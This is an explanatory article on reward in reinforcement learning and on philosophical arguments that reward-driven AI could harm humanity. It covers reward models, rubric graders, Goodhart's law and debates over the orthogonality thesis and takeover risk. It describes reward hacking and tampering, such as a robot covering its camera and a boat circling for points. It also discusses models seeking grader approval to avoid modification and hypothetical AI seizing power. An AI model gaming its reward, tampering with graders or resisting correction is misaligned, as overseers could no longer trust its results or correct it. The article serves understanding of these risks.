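# Whether AI systems could harm humanity by pursuing reward

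## What reward is and how it guides an AI system

In artificial intelligence, a reward is a number that a system receives during training to measure how well it has just done. Reinforcement learning methods use these rewards to shape behavior. The system tries something and receives a reward, and the training procedure makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. Researchers long used these methods mainly on games and robots, and now also use them on the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a capable enough system that pursued its reward, or a goal it had learned from the reward, could cause grave harm, even human extinction, without any malice. Others think this argument misunderstands what training does to a system.

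### Agents, episodes and return

Researchers call the system that acts the agent, and everything it acts on the environment. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. It takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action.

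An AI system's activity is often divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming task, and training aims for a high total reward over the whole episode. Designers of a chess program therefore tend to give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing otherwise. If they also rewarded captures, the program might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

The sum is the return. It usually gives later rewards less weight:

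G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three steps gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The same reward on every step forever gives 10, and the sum stays finite for any γ below 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, the agent has more to gain from giving up reward now for a larger amount later.

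Training runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts the network after each batch, so that actions followed by a better-than-average return become more probable and the others less so. The agent must find the right action by trial and error, so reward can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has tried. The adjustment depends only on the return, so it strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high return, including behaviour that would have appalled the designers had they seen it.

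### How language models get their reward

A language model first learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the prompt is the observation, the words the model writes are its actions, and an episode is one answer or, for a model that uses tools, one whole task. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material.

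In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older of the main methods, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from this preference data to predict which answer people would favour, and outputs its prediction as a single number, the reward. People cannot grade the huge number of answers that a model writes in training, so the model learns from a prediction of human judgement instead of the judgement itself.

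For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers more cheaply with a short program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. This determines whether an answer is correct, but developers must still decide what else to reward and by how much, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. They may also care about style, consistency or the length of the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, applied different length penalties to produce versions of its model that think for a shorter or longer time, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

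Most requests have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly have another language model do the grading, with a rubric in hand. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a rubric as a set of criteria c₁ to c_K for a given prompt x. The grader scores the response y on each criterion, and a weighted sum turns the scores into one reward:

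r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

If a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, completeness 0.3 and clarity 0.2, an answer that is accurate and complete but muddled earns 0.8. Some developers write a new rubric for each prompt. Others apply one fixed list of principles to every prompt, as in Constitutional AI. Training then usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), which grows as the policy π moves away from the starting model, π_ref. The penalty limits how far training can move the model to raise its score.

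DeepSeek kept simple checks and tests for tasks that are easy to verify, but dropped the older kind of reward model. For all other tasks, the model being trained also grades the answers, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust and reports that they require little human annotation. But because the model and the grader are the same network, they may share the same blind spots.

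A better grader does not entirely prevent a model from improving on what a rubric measures while being judged worse overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even with a stronger grader in training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

### The true objective and the proxy

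The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The grader measures a proxy objective, a stand-in that can differ greatly from the true objective.

A cleaning robot works on a floor of ten rooms, and its designers want the rooms clean. At the end of each day, a program checks a camera image of the floor and gives the robot one point for every room in which it detects no dirt. A day of cleaning gets eight rooms clean, which earns eight points. If the robot hangs a cloth over the lens, the image goes black, the program detects no dirt, and the robot gets all ten points.

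| What the robot does | Reward | Rooms left clean |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans all day | 8 | 8 |
| Covers the camera | 10 | 0 |

The training procedure uses only the middle column. Suppose the robot accidentally knocks a cloth onto the lens one day in a thousand. That day brings the highest return so far, so the next adjustment makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did. Designers who track only the reward will see it rise from 8 to 10 while the number of clean rooms falls to zero. There are mathematical results on when optimising a proxy does this kind of damage.

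Covering the camera is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It is also reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward (some authors call this wireheading). A robot that sweeps the dirt under the rugs hacks its reward without tampering, since the camera and the program still work as intended.

Reward-seeking depends on why a system acts as it does, which the table cannot show. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. By that definition, a robot that found the cloth trick by chance and repeats it out of habit, with no notion of a camera or a score, is hacking its reward but not seeking it. The robot that cleans eight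 rooms may well be a reward-seeker, since it might clean only because it believes that the camera works and it has no cloth.

As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeking robot and one with the intended aim both clean the floors, so watching them clean won't tell them apart. Telling them apart requires changing what the robot believes. If it believes that the grader now gives points for closed doors, while the designers still want clean floors, a reward-seeker starts closing doors. Højmark and colleagues built their experiments on language models around this idea. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation, so a model might reason about graders on programming tasks and hardly at all in ordinary chat. They also distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one,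 which pursues approval to protect some other aim, for instance to keep its developers from modifying it.

A tamper-proof camera would prevent the problem with the cloth, but the number of clean rooms is only part of what the designers care about. David Silver and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to develop perception, memory, language and even the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replied in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that such a robot might equally get rid of the sources of mess, "utensils, pets, children, along with their parents". That would be a catastrophe for the household even though the robot's reward was based on an accurate measurement of cleanliness.

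A designer can try to write the missing constraints into the reward. Glukhov grants that this is possible, but notes that an intelligent human has to do it and must check the constraints again whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the family. He also argues that the robot has to know beforehand what it must not do, because nobody can let it learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. This second argument applies most strongly to a machine that learns everything from scratch. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about what people forbid before reinforcement learning begins, though it may know a rule and still not follow it. The kitchen example is a thought experiment about how hard it is to specify goals, and doesn't show how often things go wrong.

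OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real and harmless case in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect performance in the race well enough.

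The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but presented it as an example of a general problem, that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and instead use something easy to measure.

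Google DeepMind (2020) explained the boat's behaviour as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, but it does not if the extra reward takes the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, Φ assigns a value to each situation, and the agent moves from situation s to s′. With γ = 1, a boat that circles back to where it began gains exactly as much extra reward as it loses. The reward from the targets in the lagoon did not take this form, so the boat gained reward on every lap.

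In the terms above, the agent steering the boat hacked its reward. It did not tamper with the score counter, which worked as the game's makers had built it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent had any concept of a grader. OpenAI's proposed remedies included feedback from people, who would presumably have marked down a boat going in circles. Such feedback is now a standard way to train language models. It is also a proxy, though a better one than the game's score.

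### The reward hypothesis

The boat's score was badly chosen, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton's well-known reward hypothesis implies that a well-chosen one exists for any goal. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is a fixed behaviour, with one action for each situation, the hypothesis is trivially true, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes. The designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. But this reward only restates the behaviour, so it is useless to a designer who knows what result she wants and hopes the machine will find out how to get it.

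Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took a goal to be a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since outcomes are uncertain, the ranking has to cover gambles between histories too. They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the ranking if, and only if, it meets five conditions:

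1. Completeness. For any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence. If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
4. Continuity. If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
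5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They already guarantee some reward, but perhaps one that depends on everything that has happened so far. The fifth is what lets the reward ignore the past. When all five hold, the value u of a history h with a step t placed in front of it is

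u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the discounted return again, with a discount that may differ from step to step.

Even ordinary goals can break these conditions. Suppose the cleaning robot should water a plant exactly once. Watering is better than not watering if the robot hasn't watered the plant yet, but worse if it has. The fifth condition forbids an earlier step from reversing the ranking like this. An easy fix is to make the reward depend on a record of whether the plant has been watered.

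Constraints cause a more serious problem. Suppose the robot should clean as many rooms as possible while breaking, on average, no more than one vase. Plan A cleans five rooms and breaks one vase, while plan B cleans eight rooms and breaks two. A is better because B is not allowed. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays in its cupboard. Plan A then averages 2.5 rooms and half a vase, and plan B averages 4 rooms and one vase. Both are now allowed, so B is better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with an abstract example, and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

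Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take these results as a reason for caution. (David Abel is an author of both papers.) They mainly doubt completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as justice and happiness have no common measure, so neither is better and they are not equally good either. A designer who writes down a reward rules that view out, perhaps without noticing. They also point to risk-sensitive goals, which conflict with independence. They do not propose to abandon reward, and they say that "dogma" is too harsh a word for a hypothesis that has organised so much good research. They ask designers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a single number, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem too,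 but argues that open-ended evolution is directed at goals in a sense that the hypothesis was never meant to cover.

None of this would have helped the designers of the cleaning robot, because their grader has only the camera's picture. Their goal is simple, since more clean rooms are better than fewer, and it meets all five conditions. The theorem therefore guarantees a reward that expresses it, provided that someone can observe whether the rooms are clean. Bowling and colleagues define goals over what an observer sees, and allow the observer to be a designer who sees more than the agent does. The designers could make the grader give no points for a black image, but if the robot tapes a photograph of ten clean rooms over the lens, the picture is the same as if the rooms were clean, and so is any reward computed from it.

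## The argument that an AI could harm people without malice

The robot that covers its camera does so without malice. The rooms stay dirty because its reward left out something its designers cared about. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the same kind of failure with much higher stakes.

### From Wiener's war game to the paperclip maximiser

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine can do only what its makers have put into it, and so must remain under their control. He pointed to draughts programs that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat their programmers.

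Wiener thought that governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because the number needed would probably wipe out humanity. The programmers would have to use a war game instead, with rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, he warned, the machine will probably find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. The points are a proxy objective, like the robot's count of clean rooms.

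A wrong purpose does less damage if people can correct it in time. In Wiener's milder example, a factory has instructions to make as many bottles as possible, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns about the unsold stock six months too late. He could have stopped the machines at any moment, but he didn't know he needed to. If a machine acts too fast for people to step in, Wiener advises them to make certain before starting it that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

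He compared such machines to the magic in old stories. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Writers on AI now more often cite King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. In the version Heylighen (2026) tells in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Midas died miserable and alone. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence* that part of the point of such stories is that a wish can go wrong in unforeseen ways when whoever grants it ignores the wisher's unstated assumptions.

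The stories show how badly people state what they want, but they aren't evidence that a machine will take the statement literally. The storytellers assume that magic works literally, as Wiener remarked. A program that maximises a game score does take its goal literally, but a language model usually fills in the unstated parts of a request much as a person would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity, applied the worry to a machine that learns its goal from examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More advanced machines would then receive positive reinforcement when people were happy. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular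 smiley faces if it were trained this way. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would not mistake the smiley faces for happy people.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that the training examples cannot settle what counts as a smile. Suppose the examples are three photographs of smiles, labelled positive, and photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" sort these photographs identically. They give different results only for things such as molecular smiley faces, which nobody put in the training set. Even for small black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else. The rule a system learns depends on how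 it generalises, and may differ from the one its designers had in mind.

Yudkowsky also told a story, which he could not trace to a source, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

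The example of the molecular faces is now somewhat less convincing, because a present-day language model can easily explain why they are not what Hibbard wanted. But Yudkowsky had another objection that does not depend on the machine misunderstanding smiles. Suppose it learns exactly what Hibbard means by a human smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent grin and then mass-produce the faces. Its early good behaviour would have given no warning of this. The objection assumes that the machine still pursues smiles for their own sake when it becomes powerful, which the example does not show.

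The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) shows how different an artificial mind's goals could be from human motives by imagining machines whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thought that such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values. In the usual telling, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser turns all matter into paperclips, including people, whom it doesn't hate but whose atoms it can use.

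Bostrom offered the paperclip maximiser as an illustration of what is possible, not as a prediction that anyone would build one. The example assumes a single, unlimited goal and leaves open how a real system would acquire it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connected the example to goals that designers might actually choose. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a system satisfies its goal as written but violates its designers' intentions. If the goal is to make people smile, for instance, the system might paralyse their facial muscles. Bostrom added that the system might understand that its designers did not mean this, but its goal would still be the one they wrote.

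### The argument premise by premise

These examples contribute to a single argument:

1. Very capable AI systems will exist.
2. The goal of such a system may leave out, or conflict with, things that people value.
3. Greater capability does not correct the goal.
4. The system will be able to prevail over people who try to stop it.
5. So grave harm is likely.

Wiener's war game and the smiling faces mainly support premise 2, and the paperclip maximiser illustrates premise 3. None of the examples supports premise 4, because in each one the storyteller gives the machine all the power it needs.

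| Step | Where it is tested |
|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI will exist | *What experiments and incidents show* |
| 2. Its goal may be wrong | *Why optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose*; *Why an agent might seize its own reward signal*; *Whether systems trained by reward come to want it* |
| 3. Capability does not correct the goal | Below |
| 4. It will be able to prevail | *Whether the pursuit of reward leads to the pursuit of power* |
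| 5. Grave harm is likely | *Harm from measured goals without a takeover*; *What the arguments and evidence support* |

The argument has two gaps. First, the "likely" in the conclusion is stronger than the "may" in premise 2 supports. If the chance that the goal is wrong were one in a thousand, all four premises could be true while grave harm remained improbable. Second, the argument needs a reason why a system that could overpower people would try to. Bostrom's reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal.

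### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He therefore rejects the objection, which many people raise, that a really intelligent machine would notice that filling the universe with paperclips is silly. The name comes from picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, and a possible agent at almost every point.

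He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can have that skill without asking whether its end is worth pursuing.

Part of Bostrom's case draws on David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics and still care only about paperclips. But Bostrom's case doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a system could be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

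Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still be a superb planner, and a machine with strange goals would be dangerous because of its ability to plan.

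Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to think about and revise one's goals. But the orthogonality thesis, they say, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

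They illustrate this with a machine that plays Go. It might work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that bribing its opponent would help. On their reading of the orthogonality thesis, it could not even consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. A generally intelligent machine could, and they expect it would then look for rational and ethical coherence and might give up its original goal.

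Their charge would succeed if taking control required general intelligence in this rich sense, but it probably doesn't. Bales and colleagues point out that the danger depends on whether a system is very good at the tasks that bring power, such as developing weapons, making money or spreading misinformation. They also observe that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without first examining their goals in the way Müller and Cannon describe.

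The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but asks why it would want to change them. A machine that cares only about paperclips can see that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to keep its current goal. It might write excellent papers on ethics without being motivated to act on them. Bostrom mentions special cases, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. But even that agent changes its goal only because doing so serves its earlier one.

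Dung makes the same reply to Peter Railton, but it is less decisive against him. Railton, drawing partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Highly intelligent systems would then tend to develop moral sensitivity by default. Because this is a claim about what is likely, it could be true even though an amoral superintelligence is possible. Dung concedes that Railton's conclusion, if correct, would undermine the case for existential risk without contradicting the orthogonality thesis as stated.

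Dung gives two answers to the objection that machines would change their final goals, as people do. The first is that the truly final goals of humans are basic drives such as hunger, which people don't revise either. This is hard to reconcile with hunger strikers, who may keep the drive but don't let it control what they do. The second is that in current AI systems the goal comes from a process separate from the system's reasoning. A training procedure can make the same kind of system very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one such as points for driving a boat in circles.

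This is useful evidence that competence doesn't depend on a sensible reward. It supports the orthogonality thesis only if the reward also determines the system's goal. Dung thinks it does, in a thin sense of "goal" that describes patterns in behaviour. But a system can hack its reward out of habit, so it may not pursue that reward when circumstances change. Dung also leaves open whether every kind of reward could train the broad, real-world abilities of a superintelligence. If only some kinds can, a superintelligence's possible goals are limited too.

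There is also an argument from metaethics, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström. It has three premises:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- The denial of scepticism: those truths are knowable.
- Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.

A superintelligence would presumably know whatever moral truths are knowable. According to internalism, knowing them would motivate it to act on them, so it would be moral.

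Realism and internalism are both common views among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is presumably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more inclined than others to reject internalism.

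Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might know every argument, give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she merely uses the words, without sincerely judging that she ought to act. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung observes is "not comforting".

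Premise 3 therefore holds up well as a claim about what is possible, because no one has shown that intelligence necessarily corrects a bad goal. It does not establish how likely a real system is to have one, and Bostrom says explicitly that his thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. Ben Goertzel objects, as Bales and colleagues report, that designers' intentions, technical limits and training material will narrow the goals that future systems have. If training on human writing reliably produced decent goals, premise 3 would still be true but would give no reason for concern.

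### How philosophers assess the risk

Bales and colleagues organise their review around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. The five-step argument doesn't address the last question, but a critic can fairly raise it, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues answer that some developers may not believe in the danger, that companies and governments compete, and that a system may behave well during development and badly afterwards.

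They also don't think a system needs superhuman intelligence to acquire power. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of less capable systems might acquire power together. People might also hand over control because the systems are useful. They ask readers to judge whether the arguments are plausible, not whether they are proven.

*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) instead starts from systems that already exist. Dung counts a system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. A chess program that tries to win and loses is aligned but weak. A person who obeys only under threat does what others want without being aligned with them. By this standard, Dung classifies chatbots' offensive or confidently false statements and game-playing agents' reward hacking as misalignment.

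He infers from these cases that misalignment is hard to detect, predict and fix, that it is not limited to one design or training method, and that machine learning produces it by default. More capable systems should then be harder to align and more harmful when misaligned.

This gives premise 2 observational support that the paperclip example lacks. Still, it is a large step from a rude chatbot to a system that would disempower humanity, especially because Dung counts a system as having a goal whenever that description helps predict its behaviour. A system can therefore be misaligned in his sense without having a persistent aim that it would defend against people. He also finds that misalignment usually makes a system less useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix the cases they notice.

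Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The authors then ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and find four main ways:

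- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and extremely powerful AI never arrives.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

In the five-step argument, either plateau makes premise 1 false, alignment blocks the step from premise 2 to harm, and oversight makes premise 4 false. Alignment in this sense is a weak requirement. A machine that pursued only obscure mathematics would meet it if it left people alone.

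Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for each survival story. They cite steady progress and the prospect of AI systems improving AI systems as reasons to doubt a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every participant gains from continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to overcome competition for scarce resources, and companies would keep building systems that are more useful than an AI that does mathematics and is indifferent to people. Oversight must work almost perfectly for thousands of years, but every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

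Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each story comes true, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

The authors work through some imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
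| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The preprint concludes that dismissing the risk requires unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. Its calculations make a forecaster's assumptions explicit but provide no evidence for them, and the results are sensitive to the probabilities chosen. For a forecaster who gives each story a chance between 0.05 and 0.25, the preprint puts the risk between roughly 24 and 81 per cent. The lower figure should be about 32 per cent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

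In *Defending Alignment*, one of several replies published by philosophers, Svarc objects that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states favour some people over others, seek power and regularly come into conflict, but this alone doesn't make them likely to destroy humanity. A father wants some money and influence to look after his children, but not unlimited amounts at any cost. To conclude that AI systems will destroy humanity because they will seek power, one would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seizing power is the best course even when it destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in the original paper.

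Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they accept the general point but doubt the comparison with states. States deter each other because each can do the other serious damage, and humanity might be unable to do serious damage to a vastly more powerful AI. They also say that they need only a modest reduction in the chance of alignment, not proof that it will fail. That is a reasonable defence of their calculation, but the second premise, that powerful AI will destroy humanity, still seems much stronger than what they argue for.

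Dung replies that the method may omit other ways to survive, such as a world with many superintelligent systems in which the aligned ones restrain the rest. Every omission makes the calculated risk too high, so he treats the result as an upper bound. The authors agree in principle but doubt that they have left out much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will skip a party, where a list with illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter covers most of the likely reasons. The comparison is generous to them, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of superintelligence.

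Kate Vredenburgh raises the possibility that AI systems might gradually take such a large share of resources that people survive with permanently low welfare. No single year's developments would seem alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition of destruction excludes this outcome, but they doubt that it would be stable, since systems that compete with people for resources until people have only enough to subsist would have the same reason to take the rest.

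### Philosophers who reject the framing

All these authors assume that advanced AI systems will have goals of their own. Bales and colleagues report that Eric Drexler argues developers can and should build advanced systems without goals in the relevant sense. The opposing view is that goals are useful for complicated work in the real world, so designers will either build them in on purpose or produce them by accident in training.

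Heylighen goes further and argues that language models are fundamentally different from living things. An organism must maintain itself or die, so evolution has given it drives to survive and compete. A language model produces text for someone else and gets its goals from the user's prompt. It has no drive to preserve itself, so on his view it has no motive to dominate anyone. It has also absorbed human values along with human knowledge, so Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to it.

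Heylighen also argues that any real situation allows far too many actions and consequences for a computer to check them all against a formula for what is best. An intelligent system therefore needs a sense of what is relevant, which language models get from human writing. He concludes that an intelligence cut off from values would face an impossible search, so the all-powerful paperclip maximiser could not exist.

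If this is correct, it counts against a machine that calculates everything from a bare formula, but less so against a language model that learns what is relevant from human writing and is then trained by reinforcement learning on a flawed reward. Such a model could understand what matters to people and still harm them, as a swindler does. The kind of harm Wiener described also doesn't require a drive to survive. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory gives it a goal, much as a user gives a language model one in a prompt, and the factory ruins him by carrying it out. Heylighen accepts that reward hacking is a real problem and thinks the remaining task is to get language models to apply the values they have learned. He also makes the more reassuring claim that they have no motive to preserve themselves, but this depends partly on what reinforcement learning adds to a model that began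 by predicting text.

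## Why optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose

The cleaning robot goes wrong because its designers chose a weak measure. But the argument for catastrophe requires reasons to expect a gap between the score and the true objective even when designers choose the measure carefully, and to expect that gap to matter more as systems get better at raising their scores. Most of the reasons offered are versions of Goodhart's law.

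### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. The law is now better known in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

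- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise. A coach who chooses basketball players by height alone, to use an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets players who are less good than their height suggests.
- Extremal: at extreme values the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down. A wind gauge that reads too low in storms beyond its design limit is a poor guide to wind damage.
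- Causal: acting on the measure does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks has taught them nothing.
- Adversarial: someone else exploits the measure for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Any inexact measure suffers from the regressional kind, but it does limited damage. Suppose that the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. Then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the expected true value rises with the score at a rate of

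Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the goal, an option that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points above average on the goal itself. The buyer gets less than the score suggested, but picking a higher score is still worthwhile.

Optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose if a few of the proxy's errors are enormous. Suppose a grader hugely overrates one answer in ten thousand. A search through a million answers will find about a hundred of these, and the top-scoring answer will almost certainly be one of them, whatever its real quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on how common very large errors are (the tail of the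 error's distribution).

Designers rarely know how a measure behaves in extreme cases, because they test it mostly on ordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point, that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation moves beyond typical cases.

### When a proxy is hackable

A cautious designer might settle for a proxy that is cruder than the true objective but never misleading. It could miss some improvements, as long as raising it never made things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, gets opposite rankings from them:

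J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

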